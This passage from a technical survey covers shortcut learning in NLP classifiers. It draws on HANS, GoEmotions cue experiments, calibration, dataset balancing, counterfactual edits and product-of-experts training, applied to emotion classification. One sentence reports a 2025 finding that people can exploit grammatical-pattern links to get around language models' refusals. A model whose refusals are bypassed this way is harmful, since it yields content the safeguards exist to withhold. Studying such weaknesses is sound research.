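BERT scored 84% on ordinary MultiNLI examples. On HANS, it scored 95% to 99% where the three rules gave the right answer, but only 16%, 4% and 16% where they gave the wrong one, well below the 50% expected from guessing. It was never right when the hypothesis swapped the subject and object, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". An emotion classifier has to make the same distinction to tell whether the thief hit the sister or the sister hit the thief.

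HANS gives clearer evidence of a shortcut than the rephrased emotion texts do, because nobody kept rewording its sentences until BERT failed, and grammar determines the right answers. Three linguists scored 97%, and crowd workers scored 76%. The crowd workers were about equally accurate whichever answer was correct, so their mistakes don't suggest that they used the same rules as BERT.

The size of a model's failure depends on the test. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, compared HANS with ordinary MultiNLI examples that also had high word overlap. On pairs where the right answer was not entailment, BERT scored 12.9% on HANS and 82.5% on MultiNLI, while RoBERTa-large scored 56.2% and 93.6%. HANS contains constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, so the models' low scores on it partly reflect unfamiliar grammar. BERT's results on emotion also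 vary by test, from near zero on the fourth-round rephrasings to 70% on event reports without explicit emotion words.

### Do larger models still use shortcuts?

In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) tested larger models on less obvious cues. Their benchmark includes GoEmotions comments labelled neutral, amusement, joy or excitement. In one version, they inserted "honestly" into none of the neutral comments, a third of the amused ones, two-thirds of the joyful ones and all the excited ones. They fine-tuned models on this data, then tested them on comments with the same pattern and on comments with the pattern reversed.

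Other versions used synonyms of "honestly", a sentence naming a country or a city, or a change of style. For the style versions, a language model rewrote comments in formal or casual language, or in the manner of Shakespeare or Hemingway. The table shows macro-F1 with the usual pattern, then with the reversed one:

| Cue | BERT | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Honestly" | 0.834 → 0.353 | 0.761 → 0.442 | 0.675 → 0.565 | 0.714 → 0.485 |
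| Synonyms of "honestly" | 0.826 → 0.489 | 0.656 → 0.572 | 0.752 → 0.730 | 0.765 → 0.574 |
| Country or city | 0.845 → 0.418 | 0.740 → 0.721 | 0.718 → 0.708 | 0.778 → 0.767 |
| Formal or casual | 0.805 → 0.313 | 0.707 → 0.348 | 0.754 → 0.398 | 0.735 → 0.421 |
| Shakespeare or Hemingway | 0.642 → 0.192 | 0.573 → 0.259 | 0.496 → 0.157 | 0.569 → 0.202 |

The countries and cities barely affected the Llama models, but changes of style hurt their performance badly. Some of that drop may be due to the rewriting itself, because the reversed test put all the neutral comments in Shakespeare's style, and a neutral comment may sound excited once it begins with "Hark!"

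These results show that emotion classifiers can learn accidental cues, including subtle ones. They don't measure reliance on words like "furious", because none of the inserted cues names a feeling. They also apply only to fine-tuned models, since a model that is only prompted has never seen this training data and couldn't have learned from it that "honestly" goes with excitement.

Recent work has found shortcuts in several other tasks. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that large language models, not including reasoning models, which it did not test, rely on links between grammatical patterns and subject areas, and that people can exploit these links to get around a model's refusals. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) found that classifiers for fake news and sarcasm relied on text length. It recommends controlling for length and also testing classifiers on a second dataset. *Evaluating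 Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes work from 2025 in which language models relied on associations they had already learned when given arithmetic in unfamiliar symbol systems.

### Does good calibration rule out a shortcut?

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort n predictions into groups B_m by confidence and compute

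ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) × |accuracy of B_m − average confidence of B_m|.

Bihani and Rayz (2024), in *The Reliability Paradox*, fine-tuned five pretrained transformers, including BERT and RoBERTa, on eight datasets. They counted a prediction as a shortcut if the words that influenced it most were also among the 5% most strongly linked to the predicted label. They conclude that better-calibrated models tend to rely more on shortcuts.

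Their figures for TweetEval Emotion, a set of labelled tweets, don't show this pattern. BART (0.04) and DeBERTa (0.03) had the lowest calibration errors and the highest F1 relative to their use of shortcuts. For each of the five models, between 68% and 79% of predictions on these tweets counted as shortcuts. But the method also counts valid evidence as a shortcut. One of the paper's own examples is the use of "awesome" to classify "This is awesome!" as positive.

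The narrower point that good calibration doesn't rule out a shortcut is correct. In the earlier example, 80% of texts contain a matching emotion word. A classifier that is 100% confident on those texts and 50% confident on the rest has a calibration error of zero, although it uses no information about events. If every emotion word were removed, it would stay calibrated, but its accuracy would fall to 50%. Texts with misleading emotion words would reveal the shortcut, because the classifier would be 100% confident and wrong.

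### Is "furious" a spurious cue?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the strictest view in *Competency Problems*, arguing that no single word should predict the label in a test of language understanding. With two labels, this means p(y | x_i) = 0.5 for every word x_i and label y. Their example is "amazing", which usually appears in positive film reviews but can also appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, so a competent reader wouldn't judge a review from that word alone.

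They also model how a dataset departs from this standard. Suppose a collector draws texts from a perfectly balanced source, but discards a fraction r of those in which a word appears with the unexpected label. The word then predicts the expected label with probability

p = 1 / (2 − r).

When r is 0.5, this is 67%. Collecting more texts in the same way doesn't change the percentage and only makes the imbalance easier to detect. The standard test statistic is z = (p − 0.5) / √(0.25/n), where p is the percentage written as a proportion and n is the number of texts containing the word. At 67%, z is 2 for 36 texts and 20 for 3,600.

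Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that words can predict a label for different reasons. If reviewers tend to like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive label in sentences like "the pizza was amazing". Replacing "pizza" with "movie" doesn't affect the sentiment, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. In Eisenstein's model, the probability that a sentence about pizza is positive is (1 + α)/2, where α runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much reviewers favour pizza. α could easily be negative for other reviewers, but "amazing" would predict a negative review only if its meaning changed.

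Eisenstein also shows how demanding Gardner and colleagues' condition is. Besides α being zero, writers would have to use negated phrases like "wasn't delicious" in exactly half of the positive sentences and half of the negative ones. Even in that artificial language, negating the adjective would reverse the sentiment. So deciding whether a word affects the label requires knowledge of the task, not just whether the two are correlated.

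By this reasoning, "furious" is like "amazing", because replacing "furious" with "delighted" usually changes the emotion. The link between alcohol and disgust in ISEAR is more like the link between pizza and praise.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue against balancing datasets. They give a training set of four phrases, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still memorise the pairs, and would then probably call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Balancing the pairs too, so that each appeared equally often with both labels, would leave the model nothing to learn.

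Their other objection applies directly to implicit emotion. They give the example that people are happy when they receive a gift, which is sometimes false but is a sensible assumption when a text gives no further information. A model could not learn this assumption from a dataset in which gifts led to joy no more often than to anger. Implicit emotion depends on many such assumptions, about funerals, exams and lost jobs, and a classifier without them would have little basis for identifying the emotion.

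The two sides disagree more about tests than about classifiers. Gardner and colleagues accept that using "amazing" helps if the goal is only to classify reviews accurately. Their rule makes sense for a test set meant to isolate understanding, but applying it to an emotion classifier's training data would discard good evidence.

### Wrong cues and missing cues

Joshi and colleagues compare cues more precisely using two probabilities. For a given cue and label, the probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the cue in a text that has both would change the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the cue to a text with a different label would produce the given label. The name of a film's director scores low on both. A word like "not" often has high necessity, since removing it can reverse the meaning, but low sufficiency, since its effect depends on the other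 words.

They define a spurious feature as one with low sufficiency. Their experiments are on inference, but the definitions also apply to emotion words. Adding "and I'm furious" to a text about a flatmate who eats the writer's food will usually make the text express anger, so the phrase has fairly high sufficiency. Removing the phrase may leave the anger clear, so its necessity can be low. By this definition, "furious" is much less spurious than "not" is in inference.

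Relying on emotion words alone still counts as a shortcut, because it works on ordinary test data and fails when those words are missing. But the link between "furious" and anger is mostly not a spurious correlation.

This affects the choice of remedy. If a cue is wrong, as "sleeping" is for contradiction, the aim is to stop the model from using it. But deleting examples that contain the cue can create a new one. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word mostly in the other two classes. They suggest balancing such words across the labels instead.

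If a cue is valid but often missing, the model should keep using it and learn what to use when it is absent. For emotion, this means training on texts without emotion words. Misleading texts need different training, because they contain an emotion word and the model has to learn how context, such as "not", changes its meaning.

Removing a useful cue can make a model less accurate. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on inference data and repeatedly deleted the directions in its vectors that revealed a chosen feature. Deleting an artificial cue, two exclamation marks at the end of the hypothesis, did little harm, but deleting word overlap greatly reduced accuracy on the examples they checked, because the model needed to combine overlap with other information. A method that erased emotion words from a classifier's vectors could similarly reduce its accuracy on explicit text.

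### Adding the missing examples

McCoy and colleagues tried the most direct remedy by adding 30,000 examples built like those in HANS to MultiNLI's training data, an increase of about 8%, and retraining BERT. It then scored 100% on HANS, and its accuracy on ordinary examples rose from 84.1% to 84.4%.

The improvement didn't always extend to new kinds of sentence. In one experiment, the training data included passive sentences with the correct label "not entailment", but none with the correct label "entailment". BERT then got every passive sentence of theSecond kind wrong, perhaps because it had learned to label all passives "not entailment". On a separate test of short comparisons, such as whether one animal is nastier than another, the extra training raised accuracy from 28% to 73% where word overlap was misleading. On longer comparisons, accuracy rose only from 26% to 33%.

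Adding implicit texts to the training data would probably help emotion classifiers most with the kinds of event those texts cover. The small gains from training on rephrased emotion texts also suggest that a few hundred examples are not enough.

### Editing examples to change the label

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid people to edit existing film reviews instead of collecting more. Workers reversed each review's sentiment without making unnecessary changes. The original and edited versions share a genre, actors and plot but have opposite labels, so these features no longer predict the label. Words such as "horror" and "romantic" stopped being useful to a simple word-based classifier.

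The table shows accuracy on original reviews, then on edited ones:

| Training reviews | Word-based classifier (SVM) | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,400 original | 85.1%, 54.3% | 80.4%, 59.6% | 90.2%, 86.1% |
| 1,700 original and 1,700 edited | 83.7%, 87.3% | 81.5%, 92.0% | 88.5%, 95.1% |
| 19,000 original | 87.8%, 60.9% | 86.3%, 68.0% | 93.2%, 88.3% |

Replacing half of BERT's training reviews with edited ones lowered its accuracy on original reviews by 1.7 points and raised its accuracy on edited ones by 9. It also raised accuracy on other kinds of text, from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews. When Kaushik and colleagues added the edited reviews to all 19,000 originals, BERT's accuracy on edited reviews rose to 93.9%, with no loss on original ones.

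The drop in accuracy was larger in natural language inference. When BERT was trained on a mix of original and edited pairs instead of the same number of original pairs, its accuracy on SNLI fell from 77.8% to 73.5%, but its accuracy on pairs with an edited premise rose from 44.6% to 64.6%.

This method is suited to reducing a model's reliance on accidental cues, but it could increase reliance on emotion words. To make a review positive, editors most often added words such as "great", "good", "best" and "amazing". Such edits teach a model that the film's genre is irrelevant and that opinion words decide the answer. Gardner and colleagues show mathematically that, under strong simplifying assumptions, edits remove the links between single words and labels if they change the label about half the time. In one set of edited film reviews they examined, every edit changed the label, and the links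 remained.

For implicit emotion, editors would need to change the event without using emotion words, such as by changing "I passed my driving test" to "I failed my driving test". They would also need to make some edits that leave the emotion unchanged. Freer rewriting may add variety. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) used a language model to make larger changes to reviews, and in some settings the rewritten reviews improved sentiment classifiers more than hand-made edits did.

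### Ensembles that absorb the cue

Another approach trains a small model on only the suspected cue, alongside a main model that is trained on the whole text. In a product of experts, training multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the small model already predicts the right label from the cue, training does little to teach the main model that cue. At test time, researchers use the main model alone.

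The driving-test example suggests that this could help with misleading emotion words but not with missing ones. Suppose the small model gives joy a probability of 95% when a text contains "happy" and 50% when it contains no emotion word. The main model starts by giving joy 50% for every text. The combined probability is 95% for each of the four explicit texts about driving tests, so each has an error signal of only 0.05, while the one implicit text still has a signal of 0.5. The total for the phrase is 4 × 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.7, compared with 2.5 at the start of ordinary training. The main model learns to ignore "happy", but it also learns less about driving tests from the texts that contain "happy".

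Joshi and colleagues tested a product of experts on natural language inference, with word overlap as the cue. Afterwards, a probe could still detect overlap from the main model's vectors with 91.3% accuracy, compared with 90.5% after ordinary training. A good model needs information about which words the sentences share, so this isn't necessarily a failure, and researchers can't judge such a method by whether the cue has disappeared from the vectors.

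Zhou and colleagues tried three other methods on their modified GoEmotions comments. AFR fine-tunes BERT, then retrains its last layer with more weight on examples that break the usual pattern. A2R and CR try to select the part of the text that justifies the label and classify from that. As before, each cell shows macro-F1 with the usual pattern and then with the reversed one:

| Method | "Honestly" | Synonyms | Country or city |
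|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 0.834 → 0.353 | 0.826 → 0.489 | 0.845 → 0.418 |
| AFR | 0.826 → 0.376 | 0.820 → 0.371 | 0.828 → 0.492 |
| A2R | 0.530 → 0.380 | 0.528 → 0.367 | 0.461 → 0.450 |
| CR | 0.483 → 0.175 | 0.446 → 0.286 | 0.669 → 0.322 |

Zhou and colleagues judge robustness by the size of the drop, which makes A2R look better than it is. When the cue was "honestly", A2R's score fell by only 0.150, compared with 0.481 for BERT, but mostly because it started much lower. On the reversed test, it beat BERT by just 0.027. AFR barely lowered scores on the usual pattern, but it helped with some cues and hurt with others.

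### Larger models and more data

Larger pretrained models are often better at resisting shortcuts in natural language inference. RoBERTa, for example, outperforms BERT on HANS, although it also had more pretraining data. In Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, the larger model was not always more robust. With "honestly" as the cue in Yelp reviews, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 fell from 0.723 to 0.161 when the pattern reversed, while the 7-billion-parameter version fell only from 0.514 to 0.472.

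A small set of edited examples can help a model more than a much larger set of original ones. In Kaushik and colleagues' inference experiments, BERT scored 54.3% on pairs with an edited premise after training on about 500,000 original pairs, and 64.6% after training on 8,300 pairs, most of them edited.

Training on varied exceptions can also help models handle new ones. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 models that answer questions about images, using 124 misleading patterns. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples improved results on patterns not in the training data but lowered overall performance. Emotion classifiers could face a similar trade-off if their training data contained too few texts with emotion words, because those words usually indicate the right emotion.
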